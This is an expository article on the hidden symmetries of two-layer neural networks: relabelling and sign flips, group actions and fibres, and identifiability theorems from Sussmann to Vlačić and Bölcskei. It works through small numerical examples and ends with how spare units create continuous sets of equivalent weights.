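# Hidden symmetries of two-layer neural networks: changes of weights that leave the output unchanged

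## Two-layer networks and weight changes that leave the output alone

A two-layer neural network is a function that multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a fixed non-linear function to every entry of the result, and then multiplies by a second matrix. The entries of the two matrices are the network's weights, and training adjusts them until the outputs fit some data. Many different settings of the weights give exactly the same function. Researchers call a transformation from one such setting to another a parameter symmetry.

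In symbols the network is f(x) = Uσ(Vx). The input x has n entries and the output has m. V is an h × n matrix of incoming weights, U is an m × h matrix of outgoing weights, and the h numbers in between belong to the hidden units, also called neurons. Unit j takes one row of V, call it vⱼ, forms the product vⱼ·x, passes it through the activation σ, and adds the result to the output with weights from the matching column uⱼ of U. So the whole network is a sum over units:

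f(x) = u₁σ(v₁·x) + … + uₕσ(vₕ·x)

Common activations are the logistic sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which increases from 0 to 1; the hyperbolic tangent, tanh(z), which increases from −1 to 1; and ReLU, which outputs max(0, z). If σ(z) = z, the network is linear, which makes it useless for most tasks but handy as a test case. Practical networks usually also add a constant, called the bias, to each vⱼ·x. Giving every input an extra entry equal to 1 absorbs the biases into V.

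A "two-layer" network here has two layers of weights and one layer of hidden units. Some authors also count the input and call the same network three-layer, while *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner and Grillo, 2026) uses "three-layer" for a network with two hidden layers.

### An example small enough to check by hand

Suppose a network has one input, two hidden units, one output and no biases, with the logistic σ and weights V = (ln 3, ln 9) and U = (1, 1). At x = 1, the first unit outputs 1/(1 + 1/3) = 0.75 and the second outputs 1/(1 + 1/9) = 0.9, so f(1) = 1.65. At x = −1, the units output 0.25 and 0.1, so f(−1) = 0.35.

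Swapping the two units gives V = (ln 9, ln 3). The output at x = 1 is then 0.9 + 0.75, the same two terms in the other order, and the output is also unchanged at every other x. The outgoing weights must be swapped too, although this has no visible effect here because both equal 1. With U = (1, 2), the original network gives 0.75 + 1.8 = 2.55 at x = 1. Swapping only the incoming weights would give 0.9 + 1.5 = 2.4, and swapping the outgoing weights as well restores 2.55.

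A permutation matrix P (a single 1 in each row and column, zeros elsewhere) relabels the h hidden units by changing V to PV and U to UPᵀ. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) gives a one-line proof that the output stays the same. Since σ acts on each entry separately, σ(PVx) = Pσ(Vx), and since PᵀP is the identity, UPᵀσ(PVx) = UPᵀPσ(Vx) = Uσ(Vx). This holds for any such σ. There are h! ways to order h units, so a network with ten distinct hidden units appears at 3,628,800 points in weight space.

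Other simple changes do alter the output. Suppose we double the first incoming weight of the example and halve the first outgoing weight. Then V becomes (ln 9, ln 9), U becomes (0.5, 1), and the output at x = 1 drops to 0.45 + 0.9 = 1.35. The same change would leave a ReLU network's output unchanged. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that relabelling preserves the output for any activation, whereas this kind of rescaling does not for sigmoid and tanh.

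### Groups, orbits and fibres

A group is a set of moves with an associative way to compose them, an identity move that does nothing, and an inverse for every move that undoes it. For two units, leaving them alone and swapping them form a group with two elements, in which the swap is its own inverse. All the reorderings of h units form the symmetric group Sₕ.

A group action is a rule by which each group element g takes a weight setting θ = (U, V) to a setting g·θ. The identity must leave every setting unchanged, and applying g′ and then g must have the same effect as applying the single element gg′.

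The orbit of θ is the set of all settings that the group can reach from θ, and the stabiliser of θ is the set of group elements that leave θ unchanged. In the example, the orbit under swapping has two points and the stabiliser contains only the identity. If both incoming weights were ln 3, swapping would change nothing, so the orbit would be a single point and the stabiliser would be the whole group. For a finite group, the size of the orbit times the size of the stabiliser always equals the size of the group. If exactly two of three units are identical, the orbit has 3 points and the stabiliser has 2 elements, which gives 6, the size of S₃.

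A much larger group contains these permutations. GLₕ, the general linear group, consists of all invertible h × h matrices, and it acts on the weights by

g·(U, V) = (Ug⁻¹, gV)

The inverse on U is needed for the composition rule, because applying g′ and then g turns U into Ug′⁻¹g⁻¹, which is U(gg′)⁻¹. It also cancels the change to V in a linear network, which has no nonlinearity between the matrices, so the output is Ug⁻¹gVx = UVx for any g.

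If the example were linear, it would compute f(x) = (ln 3 + ln 9)x = (ln 27)x, and its orbit under GL₂ would be every pair (U, V) whose product UV equals ln 27. There are four weights and one equation, so the orbit is a three-dimensional surface, whereas the swap alone gave two isolated points. The stabiliser is also bigger, because a one-parameter family of matrices, including the one with rows (3, −1) and (−2, 2), leaves both U and V unchanged. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) points out that any local analysis of weight space then includes directions along the orbit, and a step in those directions does not change the function.

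With the logistic σ restored, GL₂ still acts on the weights by the same formula, but the action can change the output. The doubling and halving above was the action of the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1, and it changed f(1) from 1.65 to 1.35. A group action on the weights is therefore a symmetry only if it leaves the output unchanged, which depends on σ.

The fibre of a function is the set of all weight settings that compute it. If a group action preserves the function, each orbit lies inside a fibre but need not fill it. For the linear version of the example, the GL₂ orbit is the entire fibre. For the logistic version with two units, the fibre contains only the original weights and their swapped copy. Uniqueness theorems of the early 1990s established results of this kind for sigmoid and tanh networks. If U is (1, 0) instead, the second incoming weight can take any value without affecting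 the output, so the fibre contains a line that relabelling cannot produce. Gegenfurtner and Grillo list this as a separate source of fibres, in which the function depends on only some of the parameters and the rest can vary freely.

Some group always accounts for the whole fibre, but this is trivial. All the one-to-one rearrangements of weight space that keep every setting inside its own fibre form a group, which can carry any point of a fibre to any other. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, therefore distinguish arbitrary rearrangements of a single fibre, which need not be continuous, from continuous maps of the whole weight space that have continuous inverses and preserve every function. The informative question is whether a group with a simple formula, such as permutations, is enough to account for the whole fibre.

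### Three meanings of "unchanged"

In the strictest sense, a weight change leaves the output unchanged if f gives the same output as before on every possible input. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition throughout. A change that meets it is an exact symmetry, and relabelling is an example.

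Under a weaker definition, the outputs need to agree only on a given batch of inputs. The next table compares the example with four other weight settings.

| V | U | f(1) | f(−1) | f(2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (ln 3, ln 9) | (1, 1) | 1.65 | 0.35 | 1.89 |
| (ln 9, ln 3) | (1, 1) | 1.65 | 0.35 | 1.89 |
| (ln 4, ln 17/3) | (1, 1) | 1.65 | 0.35 | 1.91 |
| (ln 3, ln 9) | (0.4, 1.5) | 1.65 | 0.25 | 1.84 |
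| (ln 9, ln 9) | (0.5, 1) | 1.35 | 0.15 | 1.48 |

The network with V = (ln 4, ln 17/3) gives the same output as the original at x = 1 and x = −1, and the network with U = (0.4, 1.5) gives the same output at x = 1. Testing each network only at these points would not reveal that it computes a different function from the original. This is expected, because two data points put two conditions on four weights and leave a two-dimensional set of weights that fit.

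A symmetry needs a rule that works for every weight setting, so matching a few outputs by luck is not enough. Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2026) define this rule precisely in *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. They assign each batch X its own group action, which must satisfy the two conditions on actions and preserve the output on X. If two batches have different actions, the symmetry is data-dependent. In the first such construction for sigmoid networks, from 2022, all of GLₕ acts while preserving the output on one chosen input.

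The third reading concerns the loss, which measures how far the outputs are from their targets. Suppose the target at x = 1 is 1.5 and the loss is the squared error. The original network overshoots by 0.15 and the network with V = (ln 9, ln 9) undershoots by 0.15, so both have a loss of 0.0225 although their outputs differ by 0.3. This is again a single coincidence, but whole groups of transformations can also change the outputs while preserving the loss. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) describes a linear network f(x) = Wx with a training loss that depends only on inner products between the outputs for pairs of inputs. Rotating W rotates all the outputs together, which preserves these inner products. For example, a quarter turn takes the outputs (3, 4) and (1, 0) to (−4, 3) and (0, 1), and their inner product is 3 both times. The loss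 therefore stays the same, although every non-zero output may have moved.

An exact symmetry preserves the outputs on any batch, and equal outputs on a batch imply equal loss on that batch. Neither converse holds, as the table and the squared-error case show. The survey also includes a definition that only requires the average output over a distribution of inputs to stay the same, which can be a very weak condition. In the example, f(1) + f(−1) always equals u₁ + u₂ because σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1, so changing the incoming weights by any amount leaves the average output over those two inputs unchanged.

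A weight change that preserves the loss may be enough for speeding up training, but a claim about what a network computes requires the output to stay the same on every input, or must at least state the inputs on which it holds.

### What the function can tell about the weights

Statisticians have an older vocabulary for the same problem. Their models are families of probability distributions P_θ with parameters θ. Under the usual definition, as summarised in *A general theory of identification* (Bojinov, 2020), θ is identifiable if the map from θ to P_θ is injective, meaning that different parameters always give different distributions. This definition assumes perfect knowledge of the distribution, as if data were unlimited, and doesn't cover how well one can estimate anything from a finite sample. For neural networks, the function f takes the place of P_θ.

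Dufour and Hsiao (2008), in *identification*, an entry in a dictionary of economics, give a simple example of parameters that can't be identified. If a variable has mean μ₁ − μ₂, observing it determines the difference but neither of the two numbers. They call a quantity computed from the parameters identifiable if it takes the same value for all parameter settings that are observationally equivalent. The linear version of the example is similar, because the function determines the product UV and nothing more about U and V. In the logistic version, more quantities are identifiable. The sum of the outgoing weights is identifiable because it equals 2f(0), and so is the larger of the two incoming weights, ln 9. The incoming weight of unit 1 is not identifiable, because it is ln 3 in one copy and ln 9 in the other.

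Few statisticians would worry about that last failure. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, study models that sort observations into r unobserved classes. The names of the classes are arbitrary, so at least r! parameter settings give the same distribution, which is called label swapping. They treat identifiability up to a permutation of the labels as good enough for most practical purposes, though they warn that label swapping can cause serious trouble in Bayesian analysis. They also argue for a weaker standard, generic identifiability, which allows exceptions that occupy zero volume in parameter space. Networks with an outgoing weight of exactly zero are such exceptions.

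The 2025 survey by Zhao and colleagues applies the idea to networks. Parameters are identifiable up to a group G if each fibre is a single orbit, meaning that G can carry any point of the fibre to any other. Even the linear network with two hidden units fails this condition if it is taken literally. The weights U = (0, 0), V = (0, 0) and the weights U = (0, 0), V = (1, 0) both compute the zero function, yet no invertible matrix turns a zero vector into a non-zero one. Identifiability theorems therefore include conditions that exclude such degenerate settings. No such theorem is known for most architectures, and Zhao and colleagues still described the completeness of the known symmetries as an open question in 2026.

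### Two uses of the word "hidden"

"Hidden symmetry" has two unrelated meanings in this literature. *Symmetries, Flat Minima, and the Conserved Quantities of Gradient Flow* (Zhao, Walters and colleagues, 2022) uses "hidden symmetry group" for the group that changes the bases of the hidden layers. With one hidden layer, this group is GLₕ with the action given above. "Hidden" refers to the layers on which the group acts. The name is misleading because, with a non-linear σ, most elements of this group change the output.

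ReLU networks have two well-known kinds of symmetry, relabelling units and rescaling them by positive factors. Grigsby and colleagues say that a weight setting has hidden symmetries if some other setting computes the same function but cannot be reached by any combination of these two. For example, a single ReLU unit max(0, ax + b) with a = 0 outputs zero for every x both when b = 0 and when b = −1, but no positive factor turns 0 into −1. Hidden symmetries in this sense always preserve the output on every input, whereas elements of the "hidden symmetry group" may not.

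### Why an interpreter of weights should care

People who study trained networks often try to work out what individual weights or units do, but anything they report that varies within a fibre describes only the copy that training happened to find. Relabelling does little harm because every unit keeps its behaviour and only its number changes. In the example, the inner product between the hidden activities at x = 1 and x = −1 is 0.2775 before and after the swap. A symmetry that mixed units would be more damaging. Cosma Shalizi's notebook page *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023) gives the example of a unit that responds to one grandmother's face: if an equivalent network exists in which no single unit does so, then finding that unit was luck. Shalizi's argument depends on non-linear networks having something like the free mixing of linear ones. That condition matters, since applying GL₂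 to the logistic example changed its output. Spare units are another danger. Theiss and colleagues found that ReLU networks with spare units can compute exactly the same function while their tables of similarities between hidden activities are nearly uncorrelated. How much an interpreter can trust a trained weight therefore depends on which transformations the network's activation and width allow.

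## 1990 to 1994: proofs that sigmoid and tanh networks have finitely many equivalent weight settings

In 1990 Robert Hecht-Nielsen pointed out that relabelling hidden units and flipping the signs of their weights can leave a network's function unchanged, and asked whether any other changes do so. By 1994 mathematicians had proved that no other changes do so for tanh networks, except on a set of weights with zero volume. Outside that set, only finitely many weight settings for a network of a given size compute the same function.

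### Sign flips and Sussmann's theorem

Relabelling works for every activation, but a sign flip depends on the shape of σ. The hyperbolic tangent is an odd function, which means that tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Negating a unit's incoming weights and bias therefore negates its activity, and negating its outgoing weights as well restores its contribution to the output:

u tanh(v·x + c) = (−u) tanh(−v·x − c)

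A network with h hidden units has 2ʰ choices of which units to flip and h! ways to reorder them. Together, the flips and reorderings form a group with 2ʰ·h! elements, which is 8 for two hidden units and 3,715,891,200 for ten.

Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that this group accounts for the whole fibre of almost every tanh network with one hidden layer. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, restates the theorem for a network with one input, one output, hidden biases cⱼ and an output bias d:

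f(x) = d + u₁ tanh(v₁x + c₁) + … + uₕ tanh(vₕx + cₕ)

Such a network is reducible, meaning that a network with fewer hidden units computes the same function, exactly when at least one of these conditions holds:

- Some uⱼ is zero, so unit j contributes nothing.
- Some vⱼ is zero, so unit j outputs a constant, which d can absorb.
- Two units have the same incoming weight and the same bias, so one unit with the sum of their outgoing weights can replace both.
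- Two units have opposite incoming weights and opposite biases, so one unit with the difference of their outgoing weights can replace both.

A network that meets any of these conditions clearly has more hidden units than it needs. Sussmann also proved the harder converse, that a network that meets none of them needs all its hidden units. By the uniqueness theorem, if two irreducible tanh networks compute the same function, they have the same number of hidden units, and one can be turned into the other by relabelling hidden units and flipping signs.

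The 2ʰ·h! settings in such a fibre are all different. A flip or reordering could leave the weights unchanged only if two units had equal or opposite incoming weights and biases, or if all of a unit's weights were zero, and irreducibility rules out both. Each of the four conditions for reducibility is an equation, so randomly drawn weights almost never satisfy any of them. Farrugia-Roberts cautions that training does not draw weights at random and may tend to produce reducible networks, whose fibres are infinite.

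### The logistic sigmoid needs an output bias

The logistic function is not odd. It satisfies σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), so a sign flip leaves a constant behind:

uσ(z) = u − uσ(−z)

If the network has an output bias d, adding u to it completes the flip. The shared example has no output bias, which is the same as d = 0. Allowing d to vary gives four sign patterns:

| V | U | d | f(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (ln 3, ln 9) | (1, 1) | 0 | 0.75 + 0.9 = 1.65 |
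| (−ln 3, ln 9) | (−1, 1) | 1 | −0.25 + 0.9 + 1 = 1.65 |
| (ln 3, −ln 9) | (1, −1) | 1 | 0.75 − 0.1 + 1 = 1.65 |
| (−ln 3, −ln 9) | (−1, −1) | 2 | −0.25 − 0.1 + 2 = 1.65 |

Each row also has a copy with the two units swapped, which makes eight settings. Sussmann's theorem guarantees that there are no more, because the logistic function is a shifted and rescaled tanh: σ(z) = ½ + ½ tanh(z/2). The example is therefore also the tanh network

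f(x) = 1 + ½ tanh(x ln 3 / 2) + ½ tanh(x ln 3)

and at x = 1 this gives 1 + 0.25 + 0.4 = 1.65 again. The same substitution turns any logistic network with an output bias into a tanh network with an output bias, and the four reducibility conditions carry over unchanged.

Without an output bias, the constants left by the flips must sum to zero. They can't in the shared example, where both outgoing weights are 1, so only the original weights and their swapped copy compute the same function. With U = (1, −1), the constants sum to zero when both units are flipped. This gives V = (−ln 3, −ln 9) and U = (−1, 1), and the output at x = 1 is −0.15 both before the flips (0.75 − 0.9) and after (−0.25 + 0.1). So for irreducible logistic networks without an output bias, relabelling accounts for the whole fibre only if no set of outgoing weights sums to zero. Theiss and colleagues call activations that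 are a constant plus an odd function, such as the logistic, "constant-odd". They also note that two networks of minimal width can compute the same function even when no combination of relabelling, scaling and the flips that the activation allows turns one into the other. The pair with U = (1, −1) and U = (−1, 1) is a small example.

### Why tanh allows nothing else

Sussmann's proof is about sums of shifted and stretched copies of tanh. Vlačić and Bölcskei (2020), in *Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability*, put it in general terms. An affine symmetry of an activation ρ is a set of numbers for which

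α₁ρ(β₁t + γ₁) + … + αₖρ(βₖt + γₖ) = constant

for every t, where no smaller selection of the same terms has such a relation. Every activation has a trivial one, in which a term cancels an identical term. For tanh there is one more kind, tanh(z) + tanh(−z) = 0. Sussmann's lemma, which *Affine symmetries and neural network identifiability* quotes, is that tanh has no others.

Uniqueness follows from the lemma. Suppose two irreducible tanh networks compute the same function. Then their difference, which is a constant plus one tanh term for each hidden unit of either network, is zero for every x. Two units are partners if their incoming weights and biases are either both equal or both exactly opposite. No unit has a partner in its own network, because each network is irreducible. Suppose some unit of the first network has no partner in the second either. Merging the terms of partnered units leaves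 its term in the sum with a non-zero coefficient, and no two of the remaining terms are equal or opposite. But a sum of such terms that vanishes everywhere would contain an affine symmetry of a third kind, which the lemma excludes. Every unit therefore has a partner in the other network, and for the merged terms to vanish, the partners' outgoing weights must also agree, up to the same sign.

Networks with several inputs reduce to the one-input case. Along almost any straight line through the input space, units with different incoming weights still differ, so the one-input argument applies on that line.

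### Reading the weights from the poles

A different proof recovers the weights explicitly by letting x be a complex number. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is smooth for real z, but its denominator is zero when e⁻ᶻ = −1, at z = ±iπ, ±3iπ, ±5iπ and so on. These points are called poles. Near each pole p, σ(z) behaves like 1/(z − p), and the numerator, here 1, is called the residue. Substituting z = vx shows that uσ(vx) has poles at the odd multiples of iπ/v, each with residue u/v.

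In the shared example, we measure pole positions in steps of iπ/ln 9, about 1.43i. The unit with incoming weight ln 9 has poles at ±1, ±3, ±5, … steps, each with residue 1/ln 9 ≈ 0.455. The unit with incoming weight ln 3 is half as steep, so its poles are twice as far apart, at ±2, ±6, ±10, … steps, each with residue 1/ln 3 ≈ 0.910.

Someone who knows f but not the weights can now recover them. The pole nearest to zero is at distance 1.43, so |v| = π/1.43 = 2.197, which is ln 9. The residue 0.455 is u/v, so u is 1 if v is positive and −1 if v is negative. Subtracting this unit from f leaves the nearest pole at distance 2.86, which gives |v| = ln 3 and again u = ±1 with the sign of v. Subtracting the second unit leaves only a constant, so there are no more hidden units. The poles don't determine the signs, because σ(vx) and −σ(−vx) differ only by a constant, which has no poles. The signs follow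 here from the value at zero, since u₁ + u₂ = 2f(0) = 2 requires both outgoing weights to be +1.

The values of f at real x determine its poles, because two analytic functions that agree on an interval of the real line, however short, have the same continuation to complex numbers.

Overlapping poles are a more serious complication. Take V = (ln 3, ln 27) and U = (1, −3). In steps of iπ/ln 27, the second, steeper unit has poles at all odd numbers, including ±3, ±9, ±15 and so on, where the first unit has its poles. At these shared points the residues are 1/ln 3 and −3/ln 27, which cancel. The first unit therefore shows up only as gaps among the second unit's poles. The procedure still works because it starts with the steepest unit, whose nearest pole no other unit can cancel. Once that unit is subtracted, the missing poles reappear. *Affine symmetries and neural network identifiability* contains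 the general version with biases. A bias moves a unit's column of poles sideways by −c/v, and only units with the same sideways shift can overlap. Within such a group, only another equally steep unit could cancel the steepest unit's nearest pole. The two would then have equal or opposite incoming weights and biases, so the network would be reducible.

### Other routes to uniqueness, and other activations

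Chen, Lu and Hecht-Nielsen (1993), in *On the Geometry of Feedforward Neural Network Error Surfaces*, studied transformations of the whole weight space rather than pairs of networks. According to Farrugia-Roberts's summary, they showed that every analytic transformation that preserves the functions of all multi-layer tanh networks is a composition of relabellings and sign flips. For one hidden layer, this also follows from Sussmann's theorem. A transformation that preserves every function must send each irreducible setting θ to one of its 2ʰ·h! copies, though perhaps to a different copy for different θ. Since there are finitely many choices of flips and reordering, one choice must apply throughout some open region, and an analytic map that agrees with it there agrees with it everywhere. The result would be false without the requirement that the transformation be analytic, because a discontinuous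 rule that flips the first unit only when its incoming weight is larger than 1 in absolute value also preserves every function.

Chen and colleagues, who were mainly interested in the geometry, showed that the transformations form a product of Weyl groups, finite groups generated by reflections. A learning algorithm therefore needs to search only a wedge or cone that contains one copy of each network. For two tanh units without hidden biases, requiring v₁ > v₂ > 0 selects one of the eight copies. With ten units, the corresponding region takes up about one part in 3.7 billion of weight space. All copies of a tanh network's optimum lie on one sphere around the origin, because relabelling and flipping never change the absolute value of a weight. The logistic copies in the table above are not all at the same distance from the origin, because their values of d are 0, 1, 1 and 2.

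Choosing one copy also makes it practical to test whether two irreducible networks compute the same function, without comparing billions of copies. Farrugia-Roberts describes an algorithm that flips every unit with a negative incoming weight, then sorts the units by incoming weight, breaking ties by bias. If the two sorted lists are identical, the networks compute the same function.

Helmke and Williamson (1992), in *Rational Parametrizations of Neural Networks*, used rational functions, that is, ratios of polynomials. They treated networks with one hidden layer, one input and one output, for almost any analytic activation. A calculation on the shared example suggests why rational functions are useful. The first, third, fifth and seventh derivatives of f at x = 0 determine the sums u₁vᵏ₁ + u₂vᵏ₂ for k = 1, 3, 5 and 7. Measured in units of ln 3, the incoming weights are 1 and 2, so the sums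 are 3, 9, 33 and 129. These are also the first coefficients when one expands

1/(z − 1) + 2/(z − 4) = (3z − 6)/(z² − 5z + 4)

in powers of 1/z. The four numbers suffice to find the denominator, because each sum is 5 times the previous one minus 4 times the one before that (33 = 45 − 12 and 129 = 165 − 36). Its roots, 1 and 4, are the squares of the incoming weights. Squaring removes the sign, which is the same ambiguity as in the pole argument.

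Francesca Albertini and Eduardo Sontag proved a uniqueness theorem for one hidden layer with complex variables. In *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form*, Albertini and Sontag (1993) studied feedback networks, in which the units influence one another and their activities evolve in continuous time. They showed that, under weak genericity assumptions, the map from input signals to output signals determines the weights. Zhao and colleagues list the conditions on the activation as σ(0) = 0, σ′(0) ≠ 0 and σ″(0) = 0. The hyperbolic tangent meets all three, but the logistic function fails the first because σ(0) = ½.

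Kurková and Kainen (1994), in *Functionally Equivalent Feedforward Neural Networks*, returned to ordinary networks with one hidden layer and characterised equivalent weights for what they called a quite general activation function. Zhao and colleagues summarise the class as activations that become constant for very large positive and negative inputs. That property alone can't be enough. The clipped ReLU, ρ(t) = min(1, max(0, t)), is constant on both sides, and yet

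2ρ(t/2) + ρ(t − 1) = ρ(t) + 2ρ(t − 1)

for every t. At t = 1.5, for example, both sides equal 2. Each side is a network with two hidden units, and a single unit cannot compute the function because it has three kinks and a clipped ReLU has two. The incoming weights are ½ and 1 on the left and 1 and 1 on the right, so neither relabelling nor sign flips connect the two networks. The cause is an affine symmetry that tanh lacks. As Vlačić and Bölcskei point out, ρ(t) = ½ρ(2t) + ½ρ(2t − 1), which allows one unit to split into two units with different incoming weights. Uniqueness therefore depends on the precise shape of the activation between its two flat ends.

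### Networks with more layers

Charles Fefferman and Scott Markel extended the pole argument to any number of layers. They sketched the proof at a conference in 1993, in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, and the main theorem appeared in full in 1994 in *Reconstructing a neural net from its output*. Their networks apply tanh(x/2), which has the same poles as the logistic function, to the output as well as to the hidden units.

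Near a pole of a first-layer unit, the input to the second layer grows without limit and takes infinitely many values that are odd multiples of iπ. A second-layer unit has a pole at each of these values. The second layer's poles therefore accumulate around every pole of the first layer, the third layer's poles accumulate around those of the second, and so on. The number of these levels gives the depth of the network. The first layer's poles form one column for each unit, evenly spaced within the column, and their spacing and position give the first layer's weights and biases up to sign. Fefferman and Markel then magnify the neighbourhood of a known pole, find columns of second-layer poles that are almost evenly spaced, and read off the second layer's weights in the same way.

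This works only if the columns can be separated. If one column has poles at the odd integers and another at the even integers, together they look the same as a single column with poles at all integers. Fefferman and Markel exclude such cases by assuming that all weights and biases are non-zero, that biases within a layer have different absolute values, and that the ratio of two weights from the same unit into a layer of D units is never a fraction p/q with q between 1 and 100D². These conditions exclude only a set of weight settings with zero volume, but they are much stronger than Sussmann's. The shared example violates two of them, because its biases are zero and the ratio of its incoming weights is 2, yet Sussmann's theorem covers it. In *Neural Network Identifiability for a Family of Sigmoidal Nonlinearities* (2019), Vlačić and Bölcskei object to such conditions on practical grounds,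 because people who build networks often leave out connections or biases and wouldn't consider a network with none missing to be typical.

In 2020, *Affine symmetries and neural network identifiability* supplied the minimal conditions that Fefferman and Markel had asked for, covering tanh networks of any depth, including those with connections that skip layers. Every unit must contribute to the output through some path, and no two units that receive inputs from the same units may have equal or opposite incoming weights and biases. Under these conditions, networks with the same function differ only by relabelling units and flipping signs. For a general activation, the paper shows that the activation's affine symmetries account for all networks with the same function exactly when no irreducible network with at least one unit outputs zero for every input. Tanh meets this condition because every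 such network has a pole, while the zero function has none. Irreducible ReLU networks can output zero for every input, and their identifiability requires separate methods.

In the 2019 paper, Vlačić and Bölcskei had instead changed the activation. They constructed activations for which relabelling is the only symmetry at any depth, provided that no two units in a layer have the same incoming weights and bias. Such activations exist arbitrarily close to the logistic function, tanh and the clipped ReLU. Since the clipped ReLU itself lacks this property, an arbitrarily small change to an activation can create or destroy it.

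### Exact knowledge of the function

All these theorems assume exact knowledge of the function. Fefferman and Markel observe that someone who cannot see inside the network but may feed it arbitrary inputs has, in principle, enough information to determine every weight. They contrast this "perfect knowledge" with applications, where one has only imperfect information about the map that the network should compute. Vlačić and Bölcskei note in the 2020 paper that replacing the whole input domain with a finite training sample can only add equivalent networks. For example, restricting the inputs to x = 1 and x = −1 adds the earlier network with V = (ln 4, ln 17/3) to the fibre of the shared example.

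Small errors in the measured outputs are as damaging as missing inputs. For example, suppose one logistic network has V = (1, 1.2) and U = (1, 1), and another has V = (1.1, 50) and U = (2, 0.0005). Both are irreducible, so by Sussmann's theorem they compute different functions, but their outputs differ by less than 0.004 at every real x. An observer who measures outputs to two decimal places could not reliably tell whether the steepest unit has an incoming weight of 1.2 or 50. The networks look very different in the complex plane, where the pole nearest zero is at distance 2.6 in the first and 0.06 in the second. But the second network's pole has a residue of only 0.00001 and almost no effect on the real line. Both networks are close to one with V = (1.1, 1.1) and U = (1, 1), whose two identical units could be replaced by a single unit.

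## 2000 to 2024: redundant units make the equivalent weights a continuous set

Sussmann's theorem gives finitely many equivalent settings only for networks with no unnecessary hidden units. If even one unit is unnecessary, the set of equivalent settings contains whole lines or planes, which connect settings that would otherwise be isolated.

### What a spare unit can do

The shared example has two hidden units, and only the original weights and their swapped copy compute its function. With one or two more units, there are many other ways to compute it:

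| V | U | f(1) | What can vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| (ln 3, ln 9, ln 4) | (1, 1, 0) | 0.75 + 0.9 + 0 | The third incoming weight |
| (ln 3, ln 9, ln 9) | (1, 0.3, 0.7) | 0.75 + 0.27 + 0.63 | The split between the last two outgoing weights |
| (ln 3, −ln 9, 0) | (1, −1, 2) | 0.75 − 0.1 + 1 | Nothing, unless there is an output bias |
| (ln 3, ln 9, ln 4, ln 4) | (1, 1, 7, −7) | 0.75 + 0.9 + 5.6 − 5.6 | The last two units' shared incoming weight, and the 7 |

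The first row adds a unit with zero outgoing weight. In the second row, two units are duplicates whose outgoing weights only need to sum to 1. Outgoing weights of 5 and −4 would also work, since 4.5 − 3.6 is also 0.9. In the third row, the last unit outputs 0.5 for every input, so it acts as an output bias and supplies the constant needed to flip the sign of the second unit. In the last row, two spare units cancel each other.

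Units can also cancel when no two have the same incoming weight. Because σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1 for the logistic function, four spare units with incoming weights 1, −1, 2 and −2 and outgoing weights 3, 3, −3 and −3 add 3 − 3 = 0 to the output at every x. *Expand-and-Cluster* (Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues, 2023) catalogues such groups for the common activations. For softplus, σ(z) = ln(1 + eᶻ), a smooth version of ReLU, σ(x) − σ(−x) = x, so one pair of units can contribute a linear function that another pair removes.

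In a network with n inputs and m outputs, a unit with zero outgoing weights has n free incoming weights, while a duplicate unit adds m free outgoing weights. *Semi-flat minima and saddle points by embedding neural networks to overparameterization* (Fukumizu, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2019) gives these counts for any number of spare units. For a network that sorts images of 28 × 28 pixels into ten classes, n is 784 and m is 10.

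A spare unit also makes it possible to swap two other units gradually. Each row below turns into the next along a straight line, and f stays the same at every x throughout:

| Move | V | U |
|---|---|---|
| Start, with unit 3 spare | (ln 3, ln 9, ln 3) | (1, 1, 0) |
| Shift outgoing weight from unit 1 to unit 3 | (ln 3, ln 9, ln 3) | (0, 1, 1) |
| Change the incoming weight of unit 1 | (ln 9, ln 9, ln 3) | (0, 1, 1) |
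| Shift outgoing weight from unit 2 to unit 1 | (ln 9, ln 9, ln 3) | (1, 0, 1) |
| Change the incoming weight of unit 2 | (ln 9, ln 3, ln 3) | (1, 0, 1) |
| Shift outgoing weight from unit 3 to unit 2 | (ln 9, ln 3, ln 3) | (1, 1, 0) |

### Small networks inside larger ones

In *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons* (preprint 1999, journal version 2000), Fukumizu and Amari studied which weights make a tanh network with H hidden units compute the same function as a network with H − 1. Starting from Sussmann's theorem, they found three ways to embed the smaller network in the larger one, up to relabelling and sign flips. The first adds a unit with zero outgoing weight, the second adds a unit with zero incoming weights and adjusts the output bias, and the third splits a unit into two duplicates. With one output, splitting produces a straight line of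 equivalent weights, because an outgoing weight u can be divided into λu and (1 − λ)u for any number λ.

All points on this line compute the same function, but they can behave differently in training. Suppose the smaller network is at a critical point, where all derivatives of the error are zero. After the split, the derivative for each duplicate's outgoing weight is the same as before, and the derivatives for its incoming weights are the old ones multiplied by λ or 1 − λ. These derivatives are all still zero, so one critical point of the smaller network becomes a line of critical points of the larger one.

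If the smaller network was at a local minimum, the change in error when the duplicates' incoming weights move apart determines which points on the line are also local minima. To second order, this change is proportional to λ(1 − λ) times a quantity that depends on the data and a matrix A. If A is positive definite, the points with λ between 0 and 1 are local minima and the rest of the line consists of saddle points, from which the error decreases in some direction. If A is negative definite, the reverse is true. If A has eigenvalues of both signs, the whole line consists of saddle points.

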